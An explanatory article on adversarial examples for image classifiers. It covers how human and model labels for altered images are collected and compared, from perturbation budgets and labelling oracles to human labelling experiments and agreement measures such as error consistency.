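# Human and machine labels for adversarially altered images: how disagreement is measured and what it shows

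## What counts as the right label for an altered image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" or "7". Most classifiers today are neural networks. Researchers have known since 2013 that a small, carefully chosen change to a picture can switch the label a network returns, even when a person would hardly notice it. A picture altered on purpose to produce a wrong answer is called an adversarial example. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for classifiers that resist such changes, put the number of papers on the subject at more than 3,000.

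Nearly all of this work scores the classifier against a label that a person gave the picture before it was altered. The only way to find out whether people would still give that label is to show them the altered picture. Experimenters who have done so find that some alterations change the model's label but not people's, and others do the reverse.

### Pixels, labels and the size of a change

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, x, and returns a label, f(x). A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. A picture from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey pixels, which makes 784 numbers. Each picture that researchers set aside for testing has a stored label y, the test label, and accuracy is the share of these pictures for which f(x) = y.

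A perturbation is a list of numbers, δ, that someone adds to the image x to get the altered image x + δ. A norm measures the size of δ, and three norms are common in this field. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that change, regardless of how much they change. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An experimenter picks a norm and a limit ε on it, called the perturbation budget, and the attacker may use any δ within that limit.

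The best-known budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which Croce and colleagues use for CIFAR-10. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each value can change by up to eight steps in either direction, about 3% of the range. A mid-grey of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136, and all 3,072 values in the image can change at once. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, the leaderboard's budget is 4/255. The leaderboard's ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. That is enough to change every value by a little over two steps, or a single value by half its range.

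*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a trial in which people tried to spot altered pictures. They did poorly at the smallest budgets, succeeded more often than not from 4/255 upwards, and reached over 80% at 8/255. Spotting a change is a different task from naming the object, since someone can notice a strange grain over a photograph of a ship and still call it a ship.

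The limit on changes to an image must also be measured from the original. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a published attack whose code measured each round of changes from the previous round's output. Over twenty rounds, the total change could reach 160/255, and the damage is plainly visible in an example at about 83/255.

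### Adversarial training

The usual way to make a classifier hold its answer under small changes is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network, S for the set of allowed perturbations, and L for the loss, a score of how badly the network's output fits the label y. The inner part is an attack. For each training picture, the program starts from a perturbation in S, nudges every pixel value in the direction that raises the loss, pulls any value over the limit back within it, and repeats. The outer part is ordinary training on the altered picture this search finds. A network trained this way is called a robust model, and one trained only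 on ordinary pictures is called a standard model. The gains were partial. The CIFAR-10 network of 2017 kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attack its makers tried, and the top network in a 2021 snapshot of the RobustBench table at 8/255 scored 66.56%.

The formula changes the picture but keeps the label y fixed, so training pushes the network to return the original label for every change in S. This is appropriate if people would also keep the original label for every such change. If an allowed change would lead people to label the picture differently, training penalises the network for giving the same label they would. Mądry and colleagues chose S to capture "perceptual similarity between images", used the ℓ∞ norm as a natural first notion of similarity, and left better ones to future research.

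### The labelling oracle

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a labelling oracle, a function O that takes any image and returns the label people would give it, or ⊥ if it cannot be labelled. For digits, O returns 0 to 9 for anything people read as a digit and ⊥ for a smear. Since O does not exist as a program, the study used a panel of people instead and counted a new label once 70% of them agreed on it.

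With O in hand, the broadest definition of an adversarial example is short: any picture x′ that someone made so that f(x′) ≠ O(x′). Tramèr and colleagues point out that this has proved hard to work with, because it leans on the oracle. An attack program tries a great many candidates, and a person would have to judge each one. The field fell back on something a computer can check alone. Start from a picture that everyone gets right, so that O(x) = f(x) = y. Then x′ is a sensitivity adversarial example with budget ε if

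f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

In words, the change is small and the model's label moved. The companion definition is for the opposite fault. An invariance adversarial example with budget ε satisfies

f(x′) = f(x), O(x′) ≠ O(x), O(x′) ≠ ⊥ and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

A small change to an image can alter the label people give it while the model's label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3 from MNIST. Changing 20 of its pixels, under 3% of the image, makes people read it as a 5, but an excessively invariant model still labels it a 3.

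The pairing goes back to *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, in which Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued that networks are too sensitive to changes that don't matter for the task and too invariant to changes that do. Their invariance examples could differ from the original by any amount, as long as the activations at some inner layer stayed the same. Tramèr and colleagues look only at the final label, so they needed a bound on the size of the change. Without it, an attacker could take a picture of an 8 and return any unaltered digit that the model misreads as an 8.

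### An assumption about people

Neither of the two conditions for a sensitivity adversarial example involves the oracle's label for x′. Treating such an image as the model's mistake therefore assumes that O(x′) = O(x) for every x′ within the budget, as Tramèr and colleagues state. Other definitions include this condition explicitly. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, requires O(x′) = O(x) and uses an oracle that cannot return ⊥. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires it, so a change that alters the true label cannot count as adversarial. In medical imaging, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) requires that the perturbation leave the human reading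 of a scan unchanged.

Stating the condition has limited practical effect because attack code can compute f and a norm but has no access to O. Croce and colleagues take their budgets from earlier literature, which chose them so that the true label "should stay the same". The budgets depend on this assumption, which very few people have tested.

There is little evidence on how people label altered images, even for attacks with no norm limit, where human judges are the only possible check. *SCOOTER* (2025), a proposed protocol for human evaluation of these unrestricted attacks, lists a handful of papers that ran experiments on people and finds statistically significant insight in none of them. For the 8/255 budget, Fort directly challenged the assumption that changes of this size never alter the class people perceive. He attacked a strong classifier within the budget and got it to label a house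 "road" and a sea "mountain". He then showed both pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of classes to choose from, and the audience mostly picked "road" and "mountain" too. Two pictures shown in a lecture hall are only anecdotal evidence, and the short list may have led people to pick words they would not have volunteered. Even so, the result counts against the assumption, which allows no exceptions.

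There is also a theoretical reason to expect more such cases as models improve. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) analyzes a toy problem in which one feature of the input nearly always matches the human label and many others match it weakly. An attack can fool a standard model by changing the weak features, which leaves the human label the same, but to fool a robust model it has to change the strong feature, which tends to change the label people would give. (The paper calls the first kind of attack "oracle-invariant" and the second "oracle-sensitive", whereas in the definitions above, sensitivity and invariance describe the model.) On real pictures, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that benchmark attacks on CIFAR-10 produce some "invalid" images, though its human study had only three participants.

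If the assumption holds at a given budget, invariance examples occur only at larger budgets. If it fails, both kinds of adversarial example can lie within the same distance of the same picture, and a model that gives the same answer for every image within that distance must disagree with people on some of them. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no simple pixel norm avoids this problem.

### Who changed their label

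Two yes-or-no questions sort the possible outcomes for a picture that people and model both labelled correctly before the change.

| | Model keeps its label | Model changes its label |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep their label** | No failure | Sensitivity adversarial example |
| **People change their label** | Invariance adversarial example | No failure if both move to the same new label; otherwise a disagreement that neither definition singles out |

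The digit that changed from a 3 to a 5 belongs at the bottom left of the table, and Fort's house belongs at the bottom right. Scoring against the test label separates only the columns, so separating the rows requires asking people what they see. Under test-label scoring, a model that answers "3" for the new 5 gets a point for robustness, and a model that answers "road" for the house, as the lecture audience did, loses a point.

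The table leaves out images that people can no longer label. A standard digit classifier has no ⊥ output for such images, so it returns a digit even for a smear. The second definition deliberately excludes these images. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies a related case, in which large changes to an image leave the model's answer the same, and describes such changes as the mirror image of the classical attack.

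### Three meanings of "the right label"

"People's label" and "the correct label" have so far meant the same thing. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, had to separate them because they wanted to fool people. If an adversarial example were defined as a picture on which a model departs from human judgement, nobody could make one for a human. So they defined it as a picture that causes a mistake, and then had to say what counts as a mistake. This is easy for some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, where the answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. It is harder for an altered photograph, which probably no longer corresponds to any real scene. They call it philosophically difficult to define the real class of an object in a picture that is not of a real object.

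Elsayed and colleagues used the label people had given the clean picture and assumed that their changes, up to 32 steps out of 255 in the main conditions, were too small to alter the true class. In support, they noted that people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label, while people who saw the picture for about 63 milliseconds made more errors. This approach works only for hurried viewers, because the judgement of unhurried viewers serves as the standard. Elsayed and colleagues concede that fooling unhurried viewers would require "a better ground truth signal than visual labeling by humans".

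"The right label" for an altered image can mean the source image's label, which the dataset stores; the human reference label, which is what people say they see in the altered image; or the label for what was in front of the camera. The choice doesn't matter for a sharp photograph of a dog, because all three labels are "dog".

The right label for an altered image can depend on whether it describes the sharp version, what people see after the alteration, or what the camera faced. *Contextual Priming for Object Detection* (Torralba and Sinha, 2001) includes a heavily blurred street scene that viewers describe as a pedestrian in a street. The apparent pedestrian is a dark upright blob, which is a car rotated 90 degrees. Without the blur, people recognise the rotated car. A dataset that recorded the sharp version would therefore store "car", while people looking at the blurred version report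 a pedestrian. The camera evidently faced neither a pedestrian nor a car standing on its end, because the car was rotated in the picture. The figure's caption gives no count of viewers, but the effect is easy to believe because *Using the Forest* shows one black blob that passes for a plate, a mobile phone, a pedestrian, a car or a shoe, depending on what surrounds it.

The second and third meanings can differ even in an unaltered picture. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) describes street photographs in which people are half hidden, blurred or far away, and annotators disagree because the image doesn't fully show the true label. A true label still exists, since it depends on who was actually in the street.

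Which meaning matters depends on the purpose of the label. Deciding whether a car should brake requires knowing what is in the road, even if most viewers confidently name something else. To test whether a model has learned human categories, one needs the human reference label, because a stored label that people no longer agree with would be misleading. The digit that became a 5 can be called a 5 only because people say it looks like one, since a person originally wrote a 3 and the 20 changed pixels were not handwritten.

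## How people are asked to label altered images

Researchers have used very different questions to get people's labels for altered images. The choice of question matters a great deal when an image doesn't look like anything in particular. In one experiment, two similar groups labeled the same ten images of this kind, and the groups differed only in which alternatives to a network's label the experimenters offered them. One group agreed with the network about half the time, while the other agreed barely more often than chance.

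A network labels one image, a fluorescent orange curve, as "volcano" with over 99% confidence. An experimenter could ask people to name the image in their own words, or to choose the best fit from dozens of categories or from only two. She could also show the single word "volcano" and ask whether it applies (verification), or leave labels out and ask whether anyone has altered the image (detection). Few people are likely to say "volcano" unprompted, but it is a sensible choice if the only other option is "penguin".

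Free naming, in which people label an image in their own words, comes closest to the human reference label because nothing on the screen suggests an answer. It is hard to score, though, because someone may write "bird" for a picture that the dataset labels "robin", and the researcher has to decide whether that is a match. Since classifiers choose from a fixed list, most experimenters give people a list too, and the answers then depend partly on which labels it includes.

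### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested the claim that "fooling images" could be "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had made these images in 2015 with a program that evolved patterns until a network labelled them as familiar objects with near certainty. They made the claim without collecting human data. Because a fooling image has no original, it has no test label, so only the model's label and people's label can be compared.

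Zhou and Firestone told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer. They recruited 200 people online for each experiment (400 for the last) and left out anyone who quit early or whose median answer took under a second. The eight experiments covered five sets of images, including altered digits, photographs and 3D objects as well as fooling images. The table gives the share of people, and the share of images, that matched the machine more often than guessing would. It also gives mean agreement, the average share of images on which a participant chose the machine's label. Zhou and Firestone reported that mean only for their first experiment. The rest come from a 2020 reanalysis of their public data by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

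| Experiment and images | Options | People analysed | People above chance | Images above chance | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 48 fooling images with regular patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 94% | 74% | 50% |
| 2: same images | Machine's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 71% | 62% | 50% |
| 3a: same images | All 48 labels | 161 | 88% | 79% | 10% | 2% |
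| 3b: same images, "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 174 | 90% | 81% | 10% | 2% |
| 4: 8 fooling images like television static | Pick the image that fits a label | 167 | 81% | 100% | 29% | 12.5% |
| 5: 100 altered handwritten digits | Nine digits, without the original | 164 | 89% | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 6: 22 photographs with a small noisy patch | Machine's label or a random one | 195 | 87% | 100% | 73% | 50% |
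| 7: 106 3D objects with altered surfaces | Machine's label or a random one | 368 | 83% | 78% | 60% | 50% |

Changing the instructions made almost no difference. In Experiment 3b, Zhou and Firestone dropped the story about the machine and asked people what the picture was. Mean agreement stayed at 10%.

In Zhou and Firestone's Experiments 5 to 7, people could not give the label they would normally give. The researchers who altered the digits had found that people still read them as the original digits, so Zhou and Firestone asked which digit people would pick if they couldn't give their first impression. 89% of participants counted as agreeing with the machine, even though the human reference label had not changed. Experiment 6 included a photograph of a daisy with a noisy patch in one corner, which a network labels "jaguar". Participants could not answer "daisy" and had to choose between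 "jaguar" and a random label from another image. These results show that people can often tell which wrong label a machine will give an altered image, but not that they would give that label themselves.

### Above chance on five images in forty-eight

The figures for Experiment 3a look contradictory. Some 88% of people were above chance, but mean agreement was only 10%.

Each person saw 48 images and chose from the same 48 labels for each, so someone who guessed every time would match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted people as agreeing with the machine if they matched it on two or more images, and added half of those who matched it exactly once. That gave 142 of 161 people, or 88%. The average participant matched the machine on 4.86 images. Someone who matched it on five did well above chance and counts fully towards the 88%, but disagreed with it on the other 43. None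 of the 335 participants across both versions of the 48-label experiment matched the machine on even half the images.

Dujmović and colleagues also calculated how many people would be counted as agreeing with the machine if they were blindfolded and had to guess. With a 1 in 48 chance of a match on each image, the probability of no matches is (47/48)^48, or about 36%. About 37% of people would have exactly one match, and the remaining 26% would have two or more. Adding half of the 37% to the 26% means that about 45% of a blindfolded group would "agree with the machine". The actual figure of 88% is far enough above that to rule out pure guessing, but it shows very little about how often people and the network agreed.

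Agreement also varied widely between images, which the average doesn't show. Dujmović and colleagues found agreement at or below chance on 21 of the 48. In Experiment 3b, a majority of people chose the machine's label for only one image, "chainlink fence", which does look like a chain-link fence. For three quarters of the images in Experiment 3a, people's most common answer was some other label. Zhou and Firestone had used a more lenient measure and found the machine's label among people's five most popular answers for 63% of the images, against about 10% by chance. On many images, then, people favoured the machine's label to some extent, but they usually favoured another label more.

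### The other labels on the list

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colour and rough shape to rule out labels and then guessing among the rest. They tested this with 200 people, who chose from four labels, including the machine's, for each of the ten images described at the start of this section. For half of the participants, the other three labels were random. For the other half, those labels shared a visible feature with the image, so "volcano" appeared with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Mean agreement with the machine was 49.8% with random labels and 28.5% with the competing ones, where guessing gives 25%. The network had chosen from all thousand ImageNet labels, including the competing ones.

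Zhou and Firestone anticipated this objection. In their Experiment 2, they asked people to choose between the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a round golden blob. People still favoured the first choice, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that people were picking up more than superficial features. But Dujmović and colleagues point out that the network was over 99% confident in its first choice, so its second choice might not be the label that most tempts a person. Their criticism seems right, since a network's ranking is a poor guide to which wrong answers people will find attractive.

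The choice of images affected agreement as much as the choice of labels did. Nguyen's group had made five fooling images for each category, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the category. They then tested 200 other people, half on the most similar images and half on the least similar. Agreement with the machine's label was well above chance for the most similar images but below chance for the least similar, which means that people were avoiding the machine's label. Networks were equally confident about both sets.

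In a third experiment, 198 people chose from ten fixed labels. They agreed with the network on about 26% of the images made to fool ImageNet classifiers, and hardly more than the 10% expected by chance on those made to fool digit classifiers. In a fourth experiment, 200 people saw new images resembling television static, which the researchers had made by adjusting random pixels until a network was over 99% confident in its label. Participants saw three images at a time and were asked which one contained a given object. They performed at chance overall and no better than chance on any single image.

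That last result seems to conflict with Zhou and Firestone's Experiment 4, where people matched all eight static-like images above chance. The two teams used images from different sources. Zhou and Firestone mention that a small object, often near the centre, is visible in their images on very close inspection, which may explain the difference.

For their final experiment, Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. They first asked 20 people to suggest three names for each image, the closest either team came to free naming, and used those names to guide their choice of competing labels. They then tested 200 new participants in two groups. Agreement with the networks was well above chance in the group given random alternatives, but below chance in the group whose alternatives resembled the suggested names. One of the researchers had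 removed any image that plainly showed its category. This will have lowered agreement somewhat, but it cannot explain the gap between the groups, because both saw the same 20 images.

### Firestone's reply

The journal *eLife* published its reviews of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues and named Firestone as a reviewer. One review is almost certainly Firestone's, because it mentions a message that Nguyen sent "to us" about the 2019 paper. That review covers an earlier draft, which lacked the final experiment and for which the researchers had picked the most and least similar images themselves.

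The reviewer mainly argues that the 2019 study aimed only to refute the claim that people can make no sense at all of these images. He compares it to testing a diet said to be totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, that claim is false, however little each person lost. By the same reasoning, the blindfold calculation helps his case, since 88% is further from 45% than from the 50% a reader might have assumed. He adds that the 48-label task was deliberately demanding, and that people answered too quickly to have read the whole list.

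He also objects to the competing labels. Because the researchers see images much as other people do, they could pick labels that looked right to them and then find that others agreed, which he calls almost a form of "double-dipping". Some labels may also have been unfamiliar. People were reluctant to call one image a "lesser panda", and he thinks more would have chosen "red panda". He accepts that people performed at chance on the new static-like images, but he would attribute this to the limits of human eyesight rather than to how people recognise objects.

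In response, Dujmović and colleagues reran the image comparison with the poll of 100 people and still found the effect. They also argued that Nguyen's group had claimed only that unrecognisable images can be made. They said Zhou and Firestone had gone beyond their modest aim by writing of "surprisingly universal agreement" with the machine.

The two sides agree on the numbers. The reviewer is right that people can find some meaning in many fooling images, and he quotes Nguyen as conceding that "totally unrecognizable" might have been an overstatement. But a human reference label has to be the label people would give, and here the evidence favours Dujmović and colleagues. For most of these images, people pick the machine's label when the alternatives are poor and choose another label when a better one is available. The objection about double-dipping does mean that 28.5% is no more the "true"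 rate of agreement than 49.8% is, because each figure depends on the wrong answers offered alongside the machine's label, and there is no neutral way to choose them.

Zhou and Firestone thought people were unlikely to identify the objects easily without some idea of the possible labels. They compared the images to a cloud that looks like a dog but that no one mistakes for a dog.

### No object, or no idea

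None of the thirteen experiments let people answer that a picture showed no object. That is probably the most natural response to television static, and it corresponds to ⊥, the "cannot be labelled" output of Tramèr and colleagues' labelling oracle. A "none of these" option would remove many of the guesses that count as agreement when people have to choose a label. It would also add a new source of variation, because some people would name an object on a faint resemblance and others only when they were nearly certain.

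People don't always choose an answer such as "I don't see a digit" when they should. The colour-vision test in *SCOOTER*, a protocol for human evaluation of adversarial images, includes this answer. Many participants failed to choose it where it was correct, although all of them had reported normal colour vision. The researchers attributed some of these failures to inattention.

Confidence ratings are another way to separate recognition from guessing. In a plain forced choice, a guess of "volcano" counts the same as confident recognition of a chain-link fence. Even without ratings, the spread of answers gives some indication of how sure people were. Dujmović and colleagues found that answers to most of the fooling images were spread over many labels, with few people choosing any one of them, which suggests that few felt sure of their answers.

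### Asking whether a label applies

In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) had five crowd workers verify the network's label for an image by asking them whether it was relevant to the image. The network was counted as correct if at least four workers said yes.

They began with unaltered photographs that networks had got wrong according to the test label. For the network ResNet-101, the new rule cut the error rate from 22.69% to 9.47%, which means that workers accepted well over half of its supposed mistakes. This happened because each picture in ImageNet has one stored label, such as "airliner", even if it also shows other things, such as a wing. ImageNet's makers had searched the web for pictures of a category and asked workers to confirm that each picture contained it.

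Stock and Cisse then attacked the same network with altered photographs from 20 classes, reducing its accuracy from 77% to 8%. Workers agreed with 22% of its answers on the altered images, and the error rate fell from 92.04% to 76.78% under the four-of-five rule. The network labelled one altered photograph of a jeep "ambulance", and the photograph has a red cross in it. Agreement rose to about 31% when workers saw only the eight regions that contributed most to the network's answer. Hiding the rest of a picture sometimes drew attention to a real object, such as a tripod, and sometimes removed the context that made the label look wrong.

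Verification raises agreement because a "yes" does not rule out other labels. Someone who accepts "ambulance" for the jeep would presumably accept "jeep" as well, but Stock and Cisse asked only about the network's label. A label can also be relevant without being the best one, and with no competing label on the screen, nothing prompts a worker to think of a better one. Stock and Cisse concluded that standard scores underestimate the robustness of networks. This is fair for pictures that contain several objects, since the attack may only have moved the network from one valid label to another. But workers rejected most of the network's answers on the altered images, even though the question was lenient.

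### Time, practice and attention

In Zhou and Firestone's online experiments, the image stayed on the screen until the participant answered. This gave people time to search for a resemblance, and Zhou and Firestone accept that their task may have drawn more on reasoning than on perception. Elsayed and colleagues showed images very briefly, which prevents that search. Experimenters often follow a brief exposure with a mask, a pattern that stops the viewer from processing the image further.

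Repeated trials can change the answers too. In Zhou and Firestone's Experiment 4, accuracy on the static-like images rose steadily over the eight trials, and they took this as a sign that people can learn to read such images. But participants could also have improved by elimination, because all eight images were on the screen in every trial and each label came up once. A participant who had confidently matched a few images had fewer left to choose from later.

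Careless participants are a problem in any format, and in a forced choice their random clicks pull agreement towards chance. Zhou and Firestone screened for them by speed alone, while *SCOOTER* uses a longer series of checks. Participants must pass the colour-vision test without a mistake, then spot the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. The images that follow include six hidden attention checks. Three are badly corrupted pictures, and three contain written instructions to choose a particular answer. Anyone who fails two checks is excluded. The first experiment run this way ended with 74 of its 128 participants.

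### Asking whether an image has been altered

The main task in *SCOOTER* is to detect altered images. Each participant rates 50 unaltered photographs and 50 adversarial images on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2). The images are drawn at random, so participants may not see both versions of a photograph. The task was completed by 346 participants, divided among six attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet network. Three attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

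The researchers used an equivalence test to check whether altered images pass as real. An attack meets this standard only if the data show that the mean ratings of altered and unaltered images are within 0.2 points of each other. An ordinary significance test would not be enough, because failing to find a difference may only mean that there were too few participants.

| Attack | Method | Participants | Success against the network | Mean rating, unaltered | Mean rating, altered |
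|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | 74 | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 |
| cAdv | Colour | 61 | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 |
| NCF | Colour | 61 | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 50 | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 50 | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 50 | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 |

None of the six attacks was imperceptible, although earlier papers had described such attacks that way. Even AdvPP, the most convincing, left a gap of 1.1 points between the ratings of altered and unaltered images. NCF fooled the network most often and was also the easiest for people to spot. People rated unaltered photographs lower when the altered images were more convincing, from around 0.9 or 1.0 in the first four experiments to 0.59 alongside AdvPP, so their ratings of genuine photographs depended on what else they had been shown.

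Even if an attack passed this test, people might not give the altered image its original label. *SCOOTER* defines an unrestricted adversarial example by separate conditions, including that people's most common label stays the same and that the image looks as real as the originals. The ratings test only the second of these. If an attack replaced a photograph of a lizard with a flawless photograph of a frog, participants would rate it "definitely real" even though the original label no longer fit. This is a practical concern with diffusion models, since *SCOOTER* describes ACA's outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

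Failing the test does not show that the label has changed, either. In one example, NCF adds a prominent, unrealistic red colouring to a photograph whose stored label is "green lizard". The ratings do not show whether people would still call it a green lizard.

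## How disagreement between people and models is scored

Suppose ten people look at an altered image of a handwritten 3. Six call it a 5, four call it a 3, and a model classifies it as a 3. Whether the model's label counts as an error depends on how the experimenter combines the ten people's answers.

### From ten answers to one label

The simplest rule is plurality, which makes the label with the most votes the human reference label. Here that label is 5, so the model is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues applied a stricter 70% rule to their altered digits, and six votes out of ten fall short of it. Under their rule the alteration has failed, and the image goes into the same group as one that all ten people still call a 3.

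The strict rule suited the goal of catching model mistakes that hardly anyone would dispute. It is less suited to estimating how often people and models disagree, because it excludes images that people label differently. A plurality rule keeps those images, but the winning label may have little support. If ten votes split four, three and three, the label with four votes wins even though six people chose other labels.

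Ten people is also a small panel, so whether an image gets a new label can depend on who took part. If 60% of all people would read the digit as a 5, a random panel of ten gives "5" a majority about 63% of the time, ties 20% of the time, and gives "3" a majority the other 17%. At least seven of the ten choose "5" only 38% of the time.

An experimenter can avoid choosing a single label by comparing the model with each person in turn and averaging the results. In the example, a model that answers "3" agrees with people 40% of the time, and a model that answers "5" agrees with them 60% of the time. No model can do better than 60% here, because one answer cannot match people who disagree with each other. (Scores that compare the whole spread of human answers with a model's probabilities avoid this limit.)

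### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of trials on which a model and a person give the same answer. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used it in an experiment that offered people two labels for each image. They scored a match as 1 and a mismatch as 0, averaged within each participant, and then averaged across participants. Random guessing gives 0.5 with two labels but about 0.02 with 48, so a raw figure means little unless the reader knows how many labels were offered.

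Accuracy produces a different kind of chance agreement. Two observers who usually find the correct label will agree on most images because both are usually right. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, give the example of two observers who are each right 95% of the time and whose errors are unrelated. They will be both right or both wrong on 90.5% of the images.

Error consistency corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it by adapting Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists and medical researchers use to compare two raters. The experimenter first marks every answer right or wrong. Observed agreement is the share of images on which the two observers are both right or both wrong. Expected agreement is the share that two observers with the same accuracies, p₁ and p₂, would reach if their errors were independent:

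expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of 1 means that both observers fail on exactly the same images, a κ of 0 means that their errors coincide as often as expected by chance, and a negative κ means that they coincide less often than that.

Say that a person labels 90 of 100 images correctly and a model labels 80 correctly. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the two agree on 82 images, κ is (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31. These figures are enough to fill in the whole table:

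| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| **Person wrong** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model failed on six of the ten images that the person got wrong. If its errors had been independent of the person's, it would have failed on two of them.

κ could not have reached 1 in this example, because the model makes twice as many errors as the person. At best, its 20 errors would include all 10 of the person's. They would then agree on 90 images, and κ would be 0.62. If their errors never coincided, they would agree on 70 images and κ would be −0.15. The further apart two accuracies are, the lower the highest possible κ. If one observer makes no errors at all, κ is 0 however well or badly the other does, and if neither makes any, the formula divides by zero.

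### The first comparison of people and networks

Geirhos's group applied the measure to data from earlier experiments, in which people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories such as car, dog and chair. Ten people had labelled 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 "cue-conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Two people had labelled ordinary photographs. The models were sixteen convolutional networks, then the standard design for image classifiers, and CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its makers had called the best current model of the primate visual system.

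On the cue-conflict pictures, the average κ between two people was 0.331. Between people and networks, it was 0.068 for ResNet-50, a widely used network, 0.066 for CORnet-S, and 0.080 for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The networks agreed with each other far more than they agreed with people, or than people agreed with each other. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711, and on the line drawings two networks of quite different design reached 0.793.

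More accurate networks made more humanlike errors on silhouettes, but not on cue-conflict pictures or line drawings. On ordinary photographs, their errors were less humanlike. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks were very likely using different strategies. They argued that two systems with the same strategy should fail on the same images, so a κ near zero is evidence against a shared strategy. A high κ would not prove that the strategy is shared, because different methods can produce the same output. These results are for networks from 2020 and earlier.

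### When the correct label is in dispute

Error consistency works for silhouettes because nobody disputes the answer. A silhouette of a cat came from a picture of a cat, so someone who calls it a dog is wrong. The altered digit that people read as a 5 is a harder case because its test label is 3. People who answer "5" and a model that answers "8" are both scored as wrong, so the image counts as agreement between them. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, note that the measure does not depend on the number of categories, because it uses only whether each answer was right.

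Marking answers against the human reference label makes people right almost by definition, and κ is unreliable when one observer makes hardly any errors. If the experimenter compares a model with the majority label itself, human accuracy is perfect and κ is exactly 0 for every model that makes a mistake. Fooling images have no stored label. Cue-conflict pictures are a borderline case, because someone has to decide whether the shape or the texture is the right answer before calculating κ.

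The alternative is to compare the labels themselves, as researchers ordinarily do with Cohen's kappa. Observed agreement is then the share of images to which both observers give the same label. To calculate expected agreement, the experimenter multiplies the share of one observer's answers that use a given label by the other observer's share for that label, then adds the products for all labels. This method doesn't require knowing the correct label, and it counts "5" and "8" as disagreement even when both are wrong.

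This category-level κ has a drawback on images that do have an agreed label. Most of the score comes from images that both observers got right, so it changes little with whether they share their mistakes. In the example of 100 images, suppose that the person and the model gave the same wrong label on only one of the six images that both got wrong, so their labels matched on 77 images in total. If both use 16 labels equally often, expected agreement is 1/16 and κ is 0.75. If they had given the same wrong label on all six, κ would have been 0.81. Klein and colleagues mention a variant, proposed by Goel and others in 2025, that adjusts expected agreement for accuracy.

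A simpler category-level score is the share of images on which a model gives the most common human answer. Athreya and Malladi report it alongside ordinary accuracy and show that the two can differ only on images where the most common human answer is wrong. Repeating the human mistake on those images raises a model's score for agreement with people but lowers its accuracy. If a 3 has been altered so that most people read it as a 5, the score records whether the model also answers 5.

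### Noise ceilings

A model that agrees with people 80% of the time may have a lot of room to improve or almost none, depending on how much people agree with each other. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach. Reznik and colleagues, who had ten people judge each image, calculated lower and upper bounds for it.

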